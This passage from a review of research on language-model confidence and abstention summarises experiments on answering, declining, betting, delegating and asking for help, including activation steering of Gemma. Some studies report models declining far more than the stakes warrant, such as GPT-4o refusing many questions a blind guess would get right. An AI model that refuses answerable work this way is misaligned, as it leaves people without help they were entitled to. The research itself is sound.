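| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | 0.135 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 18% | 0.097 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
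| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | 37% | 0.069 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule raised every model's score, but every score is still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The rule helped on these questions by making the models decline more often. The answers they still gave lost points on average, because the models were too often wrong even when they stated very high confidence.

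GPQA Diamond gives clearer evidence that models do not use informative confidence figures when deciding whether to answer. At the same penalties, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 68%, and its expected calibration error was low, at 0.089. Nearly all of its confidence figures were below the threshold, but it kept answering, so only 0.5% of its decisions matched the rule. Applying the rule would have raised its score from −0.274 to zero. It would also have raised the score of GPT-5-mini, which had the same calibration error, from −0.181 to 0.007.

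A model can have high policy consistency without using its confidence. Llama 4 Maverick reached 99.8% consistency on GSM8K across all penalties by stating near-certainty and answering, which requires no weighing of risks. The rule also does not always help. GPT-5-nano was underconfident on GSM8K, stating 81% confidence on average, and applying the rule to those figures would have slightly lowered its score.

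Average stated confidence also stayed flat as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as desirable, since the penalty does not affect the chance that an answer is correct. It should have changed only whether the models answered or abstained.

Developers train models to be helpful, so models may act as if declining loses points, but that loss would have to be very large to explain their choices. When a wrong answer loses 100 points, a model that is 67% sure loses about 32 points on average by answering, so it should answer only if declining would lose more than that. Even with a modest fixed loss for declining, the confidence a model needs before answering should rise with the penalty for a wrong answer.

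The models' internal probability of being correct might also have been higher than their stated confidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two may not match. But that probability would have to exceed 99% to justify answering at a penalty of 100, and the models were usually wrong on Humanity's Last Exam.

Another possibility is that the prompt encouraged answering by asking for a best answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second prompt that told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough. This made almost no difference, but the second prompt also asked for a best answer and did not specify how much confidence was enough.

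### Confidence and declining in four phases

Kumaran and colleagues obtained a much more favourable result with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, and gave each one four answer options. In Phase 1, the models had to choose one. The researchers recorded the token probability of each choice, which they rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. In another prompt, they asked the models to grade their confidence. In Phase 2, they repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer. In Phase 3, they altered Gemma's internal activity, and in Phase 4 they told the models what confidence threshold to use.

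The two measures of confidence came from Phase 1, so the option to decline could not have affected them. The Phase 2 prompt encouraged caution: it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, and the sentence "It's better to be safe than sorry."

| Model | Accuracy in Phase 1 | Share declined in Phase 2 | Accuracy on the rest | Confidence at which it declined half the time |
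|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |

All four models declined more often when their token-probability confidence was lower. For GPT-4o the change was gradual, with a 10-percentage-point rise in confidence cutting the chance of declining by about 12 points. The switching points in the last column are approximate. For GPT-4o, the simplest fitted model, which uses confidence alone, implies a switching point of about 56% instead of 77%. Because the prompt set no penalty for wrong answers, none of these levels can be judged too high or too low.

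This effect remained after the earlier controls for difficulty, wording and topic, and after another for how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question. But the control for wording and topic is incomplete, because it reduces each question to ten numbers, which keep only 23% of the variation in a standard numerical summary of the questions' meaning. A model could still be declining certain types of question that those ten numbers don't distinguish.

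Stated confidence predicted whether models declined to answer about as well as token probabilities did, despite its lower AUROC. The table reports pseudo-R², which is higher when a statistical model predicts the decisions better. The controls alone gave values between 0.03 and 0.08.

| Model | AUROC for correctness: token / stated | Pseudo-R², token | Pseudo-R², stated | Pseudo-R², both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
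| GPT-4o | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 / 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Using both measures gave the best prediction for every model, so each contains information the other lacks. The models stated their grades in a separate prompt, so stating them could not have influenced the decision to decline. Something behind the grades must also affect that decision, and it is only weakly related to whether the model's answer is correct. This may help explain why Gemma declined 27% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only about 2 points higher than in Phase 1.

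The researchers recorded Gemma's internal activity just before it answered in Phase 1. This activity predicted whether Gemma would later decline to answer, well beyond what both kinds of confidence predicted. The researchers do not know what the additional information is, but it does not seem to be hidden information about the right answer, because a probe trained to detect correctness added nothing to the prediction.

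Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in Phase 2, which left about 40 refusals to analyse. Llama behaved much like the models in RiskEval. Because it was excluded, the finding that confidence predicts declining in every model applies only to models that decline fairly often.

### Changing Gemma's confidence from inside

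Confidence and declining to answer could be correlated because something else causes both, so in Phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the model using activation steering. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes a prompt. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that differs between confident and unconfident trials, then added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activations.

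To find the steering pattern, they took Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by the probability of its best answer minus the probability of declining. They averaged the activations separately for 25 questions near the top and 25 near the bottom, with option numbers balanced in each group. The pattern was the difference between the two averages. They applied it at different strengths to 500 other questions.

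Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of these questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence push, as one would expect if the additional questions Gemma answered were harder for it.

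The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because the shift is a change in the same probabilities that determine the decision. Gemma always printed its most probable option, so it declined exactly when "5", the option to decline, was more probable than each of the four answers.

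The same problem affects the steering pattern. The two groups of chosen questions differed in the probability of declining (12% and 27%) as well as in the probability of the best answer (64% and 29%), so the pattern might represent willingness to answer rather than confidence in the answer. The best answer became more probable when steering made declining less probable, but because the probabilities have to add up to 1, some of that increase would happen even if the pattern represented only willingness to answer.

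Steering shows that this pattern of activity controls whether Gemma declines. A better test of whether the pattern represents confidence would be to take it from Phase 1, when Gemma could not decline, and check whether adding it also changes Gemma's stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues took it from Phase 2 because steering usually works best with patterns from the setting where they will be used.

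### Telling models the threshold

In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, then answer if the rating was above a threshold and choose "5" if it was below. The threshold ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Choosing "5" now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may be more attractive than declining to answer.

All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, and confidence from Phase 1 still predicted which questions they declined. If a model followed the instruction exactly, it would answer every question on which its token-probability confidence was 80% when the threshold was below 80%, and decline them all when the threshold was higher. Each extra point of confidence would raise the threshold at which it switches by one point.

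| Model | Switching threshold at 80% confidence | Rise in switching threshold per point of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 1.05 |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 1.80 |

DeepSeek followed the rule very loosely, although it looks nearly ideal here. Its fitted curve implies that, at 80% confidence, it would still decline about 19% of the time with a threshold of 20% and answer about 35% of the time with a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o was much too cautious. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model should decline no questions at that threshold.

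The prompt's wording also made a large difference. Gemma mostly ignored the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, declining less than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one with which Gemma declined every question at a threshold of 100%. The result shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold under favourable wording, but not that it usually would.

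### How confidence can predict refusals that ignore the penalty

A model can use its confidence to choose which questions to decline but ignore the penalty for wrong answers when deciding how many to decline. Suppose a well-calibrated model is given 100 questions, 25 each at 55%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence, and always declines when its confidence is below 60%. It declines the same 25 questions whatever the penalty is.

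| Penalty | Threshold | Questions the model declines | Questions it should decline | Model's expected points | Best expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 0 | 52.5 | 55 |
| 4 | 80% | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | 25 | 75 | −37.5 | 12.5 |

This model's confidence perfectly predicts which questions it declines, so the model would do very well in Phase 2. In RiskEval, its abstention rate would stay the same as the penalty rose, and its score would fall sharply at high penalties. Phase 2 could not have revealed this fault because it kept the costs fixed.

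Phase 4 did vary the threshold, and the models responded to the changes. The simplest explanation for the difference from RiskEval is that the Phase 4 prompt gave the model the threshold and told it to compare that with its confidence, while in RiskEval the model first has to work out the threshold from the penalty. But the two studies also differ in several other ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues, Phase 4 |
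|---|---|---|
| Prompt supplies | A penalty | A confidence threshold |
| Main request | Give a best answer and a confidence figure | Rate confidence silently, then answer or choose "5" |
| Way to decline | Write "ABSTAIN" | Choose a number, as for any answer |
| Meaning of declining | No points | Advice from an all-knowing model |
| Questions | Exam, science and maths questions | Multiple-choice questions about obscure facts |

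The choice of models probably matters less than the prompt. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next. In Phase 2, the DeepSeek model declined 82% of the questions and the Qwen model declined 44%, while the versions in RiskEval declined almost none. Harder questions do not explain the difference either, because a model that followed its confidence should decline more of the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, unless it was even more overconfident about them.

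Some evidence supports the missing-step explanation. In a 2025 study that Moon describes, Cheng-Kuang Wu and others gave frontier models multiple-choice questions with different rewards and penalties. The models refused more often as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. They chose better when the prompts split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

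### When a stated threshold is not enough

In Moon's experiments, supplying the threshold did not always work. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some other open models with up to 32 billion, on short factual questions. Moon told the models in the prompt that they should abstain if their probability of being correct was below a threshold t, and that abstaining would earn t times the score of a correct answer.

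With a threshold of 75%, the 12 small models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" increased this to 91%. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

An experimenter who tried only one threshold could have mistaken the jump to 91% for careful use of confidence. The line increased abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, so the models were responding to the explicit option to abstain. The experiments of Kumaran and colleagues included a similar numbered option, which may partly explain why their models declined so much more than those in RiskEval.

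An abstention rate of 93% left little room for a further rise. A model should abstain that often at every threshold if it puts its chance of being right below 50% on nearly every question. But four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions in this format, and raising the threshold increased their rates by at most 3.4 points.

Without the added line, some of the models' decisions were inconsistent with each other, regardless of how confident the models were. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 75%, unless the change in the prompt alters its confidence or its decisions are partly random. On average, the 12 models broke this pattern on 13.5% of the questions, and one model broke it on 40%.

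Moon also ran a test in which the models didn't have to estimate their confidence. The prompt gave each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt left out the question and answer, so the presence of a real answer seems to interfere with comparing the given probability to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with their answers present, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

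These results do not contradict Phase 4, because three of the four models in Phase 4 were larger than any of Moon's, and Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, needed a specially chosen prompt. Moon also describes a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as a stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

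Models can also fail to abstain when they have good grounds to reject every option. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim (2026) removed the correct option from maths questions, allowed models to abstain and penalised them for choosing any remaining option. The models still chose a wrong option on some questions they had answered correctly with the full list, even when the instructions warned that there might be no valid option.

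### Applying or training the threshold

If a model does not apply the threshold, a developer can apply it from outside, as Wang and colleagues did after the fact. Moon tried this with each model's P(true) for its own answer, rescaled to match accuracy. At a 50% threshold, the 12 small models answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were correct. With the "I abstain" line, they had answered only 7%. Applying the threshold from outside scored clearly higher at 50%, but at 75% the difference was too small to be sure of.

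The outside rule depends on calibration data that resemble the questions. When Moon calibrated P(true) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the models answered too often. At a threshold of 75%, they scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

Training a model to follow the threshold had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 17% of the questions at an untrained threshold of 30% but 31% at 50%, although it should answer fewer at a stricter threshold. Another version, trained at four thresholds, did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But the rule it had learned was easy to disrupt, since a request to keep the reply to a few words made it answer 93% of the questions at the 75% threshold.

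### Models from later in 2026

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 15,000 questions. Half had an answer and half called for a refusal, for example because information was missing. They gave each question its own penalty for errors. To set these penalties, they had language models compare the questions in groups of four and pick those where a mistake would do the most and least harm. Models lost 2 points for refusing an answerable question.

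Half of the questions called for a refusal, and the newer models did decline some, giving a substantive answer to between 41% and 67% of all questions. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it refused only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 92% for Gemini, and it made more of the serious mistakes. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.73 and Gemini scored 0.82.

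Longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 77% of the answerable questions correctly at its highest reasoning setting, up from 61% without reasoning, but its rate of correct refusals fell from 79% to 63%. Its utility score rose only from 0.70 to 0.73.

These results do not show whether the newer models use their stated confidence, because Lei and colleagues did not ask for it in the main comparison. They left it out partly because reporting confidence can change a model's behaviour. Answering RiskEval's question would require a different experiment on the same models. Researchers would state each question's penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt, ask for confidence in a separate conversation and check each decision against the threshold (L − 2)/(1 + L).

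## Whether bets, delegation and requests for help agree

RiskEval and the experiments of Kumaran and colleagues compare a model's decisions with a confidence figure. Researchers can also compare the decisions with one another, without that figure. Each decision implies a level of confidence, and these levels should match if the model bases every decision on the same probability.

### One probability for every task

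Suppose a model has answered a question and can swap its answer for a sure reward. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. The model keeps its answer when the sure reward is below 0.6 points and swaps it when the reward is higher, so its implied confidence is 60%. In a separate conversation, it is offered a bet on the same answer that wins 1 point if the answer is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. The model takes the bet, although the bet gains points on average only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right.

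If the model cares only about its average score, no single probability explains both choices. At 60% confidence, the bet loses 1 point on average (0.4 × 4 − 0.6). The bet breaks even at 80% confidence, but at that level or higher the model should have turned down a sure reward of 0.7.

Other tasks give bounds on confidence in the same way:

| Task | Choice | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sure reward of s points | Keeps its answer | At least s |
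| Bet that wins W points or loses L | Takes the bet | At least L/(W + L) |
| Teammate who is right with probability a | Answers alone | At least a |
| Expert who is right with probability a and costs k points | Answers alone | At least a − k |

The opposite choice implies that the model's confidence is at or below the same value. A single choice gives only a bound, so the experimenter has to vary the payoffs to find where the model switches.

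Two tasks can disagree on the level of confidence or on which answers get more of it. If sure rewards imply probabilities of 40% and 60% for two answers and bets imply 60% and 80%, the tasks put the answers in the same order but at different levels. That would suggest a common signal with a bias in at least one task. If the order also differs, the tasks may not share a signal. A correlation between tasks tests only whether they agree on the order.

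Hidden preferences can also make choices look inconsistent. In the example, a model that was 90% sure could reasonably make both choices if it valued the first 0.6 of a point much more than the remaining 0.4. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied such preferences by inferring the thresholds at which models hand over a decision instead of acting, in settings such as loan approval and autonomous driving. The thresholds differed widely between models, and neither architecture nor scale predicted them. A model that hands over a decision may doubt its answer or be especially averse to errors. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs several tasks, preferably with the same possible scores in each.

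### Whether the tasks share a signal

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) turned the opt-out test into a Delegate Game. A model first sees 50 earlier questions and learns which of them a teammate got right. It can then answer each new question or leave it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team, so the model should answer when it is more likely than the teammate to be right.

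Before the game, Ackerman tested the models on the same questions and recorded whether each answer was right. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also calculated the entropy over the answer options. The models are not asked for a confidence figure during the game.

A model might delegate questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as subject, answer type, question length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of the share of college-educated people who would answer the question correctly.

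Across 17 models from 2024 and 2025 and four sets of questions, the correlation between having answered a question correctly beforehand and choosing to answer it never exceeded 0.3 after these controls. Entropy predicted the choice better, with correlations up to almost 0.5. Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well. Nearly 30% of the cues that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they were better than average at those questions.

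In the steering experiment on Gemma, the option to decline shared probability with the answers, so making one more likely left less for the others. The same could happen here, so Ackerman had some models output only the decision to answer or decline, then showed them the question again if they had chosen to answer. Entropy generally still predicted the decision, though less strongly.

Ackerman also compared delegation with direct confidence reports and with a Pass Game, which gave 1 point for a right answer, took 1 away for a wrong answer and gave 0 for passing. Under these rules, a model should pass when its confidence is below 50%. The Pass Game gave broadly similar results to the Delegate Game, but passing depended more than delegation did on the model's estimate of how hard the question was for people. Confidence reports also followed surface cues more closely than delegation did. Models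 therefore seem to use some of the same information in all three tasks but weight it differently.

The models also often delegated the wrong number of questions. OpenAI's models almost always answered too many themselves, while Grok 3 tended to delegate too much. Grok 3 left one question to a teammate after counting that the teammate had got only 5 of 50 right. This choice implies that Grok 3 was at most 10% confident in its own answer, yet the tokens of its earlier answer had an average probability of 74%. Average token probability is not the chance of being right, but the gap is large. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of its two members, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

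Models' answers can also change between tasks. When models chose to answer a question in the Delegate Game, nearly 30% of their answers differed from the ones they had given beforehand. A bet and a decision to delegate may therefore concern different answers, in which case they need not imply the same probability.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give. The model sees a question again without its earlier answer, is told that the answer was wrong, and is asked for a different one. To comply, it has to work out what it would have said and avoid saying it. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told that their earlier answer had been lost.

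Many models changed more answers when told they had been wrong, but they could have done so by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Ackerman checked for these strategies by measuring accuracy on questions the model had first got wrong, how often it moved to its original second choice, and whether entropy rose. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. Even the best models changed their answers at most about half as often as they should have. Success in this game did not closely match success in the Delegate Game. This is not evidence against a common confidence signal, because a model can be unsure of its answer without being able to predict what the answer will be.

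Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, ran a test closer to the one with Natua the dolphin. Vision-language models and reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards) had to tell two stimuli apart. They were rewarded for correct choices and penalized for wrong ones, but could also decline to choose. The researchers measured how declining varied with the similarity of the stimuli, and found limited evidence that uncertainty informed the decisions. The associative objection is especially serious for the reinforcement learning agents because they learn from rewards.

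### Five channels in MIRROR

The widest comparison of tasks is by Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, which tested 16 models from eight laboratories. Its bank of 5,000 questions covers eight subject areas, and models met the questions through five behavioural channels, each in a fresh conversation. The payoffs determine what each channel can reveal about a model that maximises its average score:

| Channel | Payoffs | Best policy |
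|---|---|---|
| Bet | Win or lose a stake of 1 to 10 points | Stake 10 above 50% confidence and 1 below |
| Opt-out | 3 points if right, −1 if wrong, 1 for skipping | Answer above 50% confidence |
| Choice of question | Hard: 5 if right, −3 if wrong. Easy: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | Depends on confidence in both questions |
| Tools | None stated | No threshold |
| Free response | None | No threshold |

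Betting and opting out have the same switching point, so a consistent model should stake 10 points on exactly the questions it would not skip. MIRROR's agreement index averages the rank correlations between all ten pairs of channels, including signals such as hedging and response length in the free responses, so it does not test whether the two choices match. A perfect score would require bets to rise gradually with confidence, even though the payoffs favour only the highest and lowest stakes.

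Agreement was still low. MIRROR gives the index for only eight models, and it ranges from −0.061 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.356 for DeepSeek-R1, with five of the eight below 0.1. Elsewhere, the paper lists one of the eight, Qwen-3-235B, as an excluded model whose calls had all failed. A low index could mean that the channels share no signal, but it could also result from stakes that never vary or free responses that reveal little about doubt.

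A separate experiment tested whether models' knowledge of their own abilities carries over between subjects. Each model did about 150 tasks that depended on a skill from another subject. A transfer index measured the correlation between the model's accuracy in that skill and the confidence its behaviour showed on the task. The index ranged from 0.019 to 0.175 across 11 models. MIRROR averages the sizes of the correlations and ignores their signs, so the index can't be negative, and a model that was more confident on tasks where it was less skilled would also count as showing transfer. With 150 independent tasks, chance alone would give a correlation of about 0.065 in size, and three of the models scored below that.

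MIRROR's main practical result comes from two-part tasks in which models could proceed, use a tool or defer. In subjects where a model was weak, it proceeded and gave a wrong answer 60.0% of the time. Telling models their own test scores barely changed this rate (60.5%), and also telling them how to act on the scores lowered it to 51.4%. The rate fell to 14.3% when an external rule determined the choice instead.

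The fall from 60.0% to 14.3% is the 76% reduction given in the abstract. A comparison table in the same paper gives 62%, which matches a fall from 562 to 214 failures per 1,000 tasks. Both percentages overstate the practical benefit, because handing over a task never counts as a failure, even if the helper gets it wrong. When MIRROR assumed that helpers were right half the time, the external rule raised the share of successful tasks from 37% to 47%.

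### Fitting one belief to sixteen prompts

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the idea of a single probability more directly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, three to ask how likely the event was, one to ask for an ordinary decision, and 12 to ask for decisions with specified thresholds, error costs or bets.

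The 12 decisions formed matched sets. For example, a threshold of 20% is equivalent to a missed case costing four times as much as a false alarm, and to a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden belief z, and that the model's chance of acting at a threshold t follows

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t)

If α is 0, the model acts half the time when z equals t, as it should at the threshold. A larger β makes the switch from not acting to acting sharper. With α = 0, β = 3 and a belief of 50%, a model acts about 98% of the time at a threshold of 20%.

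The main analysis gave each decision prompt its own intercept and slope, so it tests for a common signal but still allows for a model that switches decisions at the wrong probability. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from the probability reports predicted the decisions well, and beliefs inferred from the decisions predicted the reports well. The predictions put a pair of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

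A stricter analysis used the same α and β for thresholds, error costs and bets. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of these framings and used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models but were much worse for weaker ones. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to act when the prompt described acting as placing a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the paper shows, showed little of this effect.

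This is the best evidence that one probability can guide several kinds of choice. It conflicts with the low agreement in MIRROR, but MIRROR mostly tested older models, and two of its channels had no stated payoffs. The beliefs also differ, since Smolin and Wilder asked about outside events rather than the model's own accuracy. A model could have a stable belief that a patient is ill without a stable estimate of its own chance of answering a question correctly.

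### Errors in weighing payoffs

A model may have a useful confidence signal and still choose badly because it misjudges the costs. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could answer a question themselves or ask an expert. The test used 2,291 multiple-choice questions, each under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed fee and waiting cost. A right answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, and the fee and waiting cost applied even if the expert was wrong.

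Under the expected-score rule, a model should ask an expert for help when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the total penalty for asking. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the penalty is 0.2 points, the model should ask when its confidence is below 60%. You et al. measured confidence the same way as Kumaran et al., using rescaled token probabilities from a separate prompt.

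All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth, and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth.

But the models responded poorly to the value of the help. At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert scored −0.5 or less, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, which no level of confidence can justify. With an expert who is right 80% of the time and no fixed fee, asking would be better only if the model's own chance of being right were below −70%, which is impossible.

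The models also responded wrongly to small penalties and better experts. Raising the penalty for waiting from 0 to 0.1 points should have reduced requests for help by 10 to 16 percentage points, but four models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often. When help carried no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6.

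The problem is common but not universal. In a wider test of 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, 28 asked for help on clearly more than 5% of the questions at the highest waiting cost, and 16 of those asked on clearly more than half.

You and colleagues tested whether arithmetic was to blame by removing the knowledge questions. They told each of the seven models its chance of being right, the expert's accuracy and the cost, then had it choose between answering and asking. The models chose the better action on 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, compared with 50% for always answering or always asking. When given the expected score of each action, they chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. The models could already tell which of two numbers was larger almost every time, so much of the difficulty was in combining the accuracy and cost into a score.

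You et al. turned the models' reasoning off and took each decision from the first token of the reply, so the models had to do the subtraction without writing out any steps. Most current systems do not have this restriction.

On real questions, supplying the expected scores did not solve the problem. When the prompt gave the expected score for asking, the first small penalty still increased requests in all seven models. A table that also included the model's own confidence usually reduced answer accuracy, by up to 35.6 percentage points. Experimenters who supply these scores therefore have to check whether the prompt also changed the answer to which the confidence referred.

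*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. The models judged the probability of events such as a student dropping out, then decided whether to act. In one case, the penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who later dropped out, so the model should offer support when the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%.

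Yamin and colleagues separated two errors that can lead to a wrong decision. The model might change its probability when it sees the stakes, although the evidence is the same, or it might choose an action that does not follow from the probability it gives alongside the decision. Without written reasoning, the models made both errors. Their probabilities shifted by much more than random sampling would explain, and between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply.

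Working through the payoffs in writing greatly helped Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, which then contradicted their own probability in only 5% to 8% of cases. The other three models still did so in 15% to 50% of cases when they reasoned in writing or had a worked example. Models also often failed to notice missing information. When asked which error penalties, if any, a prompt had left out, they classified only 11% to 43% of prompts correctly without written reasoning.

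### Habits tied to wording and labels

A model can also choose an option for reasons unrelated to confidence or payoffs. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a betting task from research on people. The models saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules, judged whether new strings followed the same rules, and bet one or two sweets on each judgment.

Thirty-seven models always staked the same amount, and 29 of them staked one sweet rather than two. Gemma 3 27B always staked one sweet although it was right on 86.7% of the judgments, which is a poor strategy if a right answer wins the stake and a wrong one loses it. Always staking two sweets is not necessarily a mistake, because a model that picks the likelier of two options is at least 50% sure of it. Bets in such a task can reveal degrees of confidence only if the model dislikes risk or the larger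 bet has worse odds.

Hou and colleagues then gave 51 of the models the same bets with the amounts labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter on at least 90% of their bets, whatever amount it stood for. Only seven switched letters to stay with the same amount on at least 80% of bets. Constant bets therefore mostly reflected a preference for a label and are weak evidence of how sure the models were.

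The models did have information about their accuracy. On a separate set of two-choice questions, Hou and colleagues could compare token probabilities with stated confidence in 41 models. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence. A model that always makes the same bet may therefore still have this information.

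Wording had similar effects on requests for help. In a test where no points were at stake for asking, You and colleagues added a statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. Five of the seven models then asked more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 percentage points. In another test, they moved the penalty from asking to answering, which should have reversed its effect. Six of the models changed their behaviour less than the rule requires. Mentioning an expert's delay or price may make models more likely to ask simply by drawing attention to that option.

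Offers of help with equal expected value can test a model's consistency regardless of its confidence. A free expert who is right 80% of the time and a 95% expert whose help deducts 0.15 points are both worth 0.8 points on average, so a model should ask both or neither. In an experiment by You and colleagues, Qwen3-4B asked for help 7.6 percentage points more often when free help became more accurate but carried a deduction equal to the gain. Replacing a deduction for waiting with an equal fixed deduction also changed decisions.

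*Nudgeability* (2026) tested whether expressions of confidence have an effect of their own by keeping the problem and the preceding reasoning the same and changing only whether the wording expressed confidence or doubt. This changed how often open-weight models delegated by a median of 20.6 percentage points, but a median of only 42% of the changed decisions were well targeted. Delegation can therefore follow confident or doubtful wording even when that wording is a poor guide to the model's ability.

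### What training improves

Fine-tuning can improve choices without making them more consistent. You et al. trained three models to choose the action with the higher expected score, using three training methods. On new questions with point deductions like those in training, regret (the average number of points lost by choosing the worse action) fell by 59% to 87%. But when they presented three conditions of equal value, the models failed to make the same choice in all three in 11–31% of cases, up from 5–10% before training.

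These results are compatible, because a model that always asks for help is perfectly consistent, however much it loses. Two comparison models with altered training data had inconsistency below 1%, but they rarely switched between asking and answering at any value of help. Training made the main models respond to accuracy and cost, so they had more opportunities to treat equivalent offers differently.

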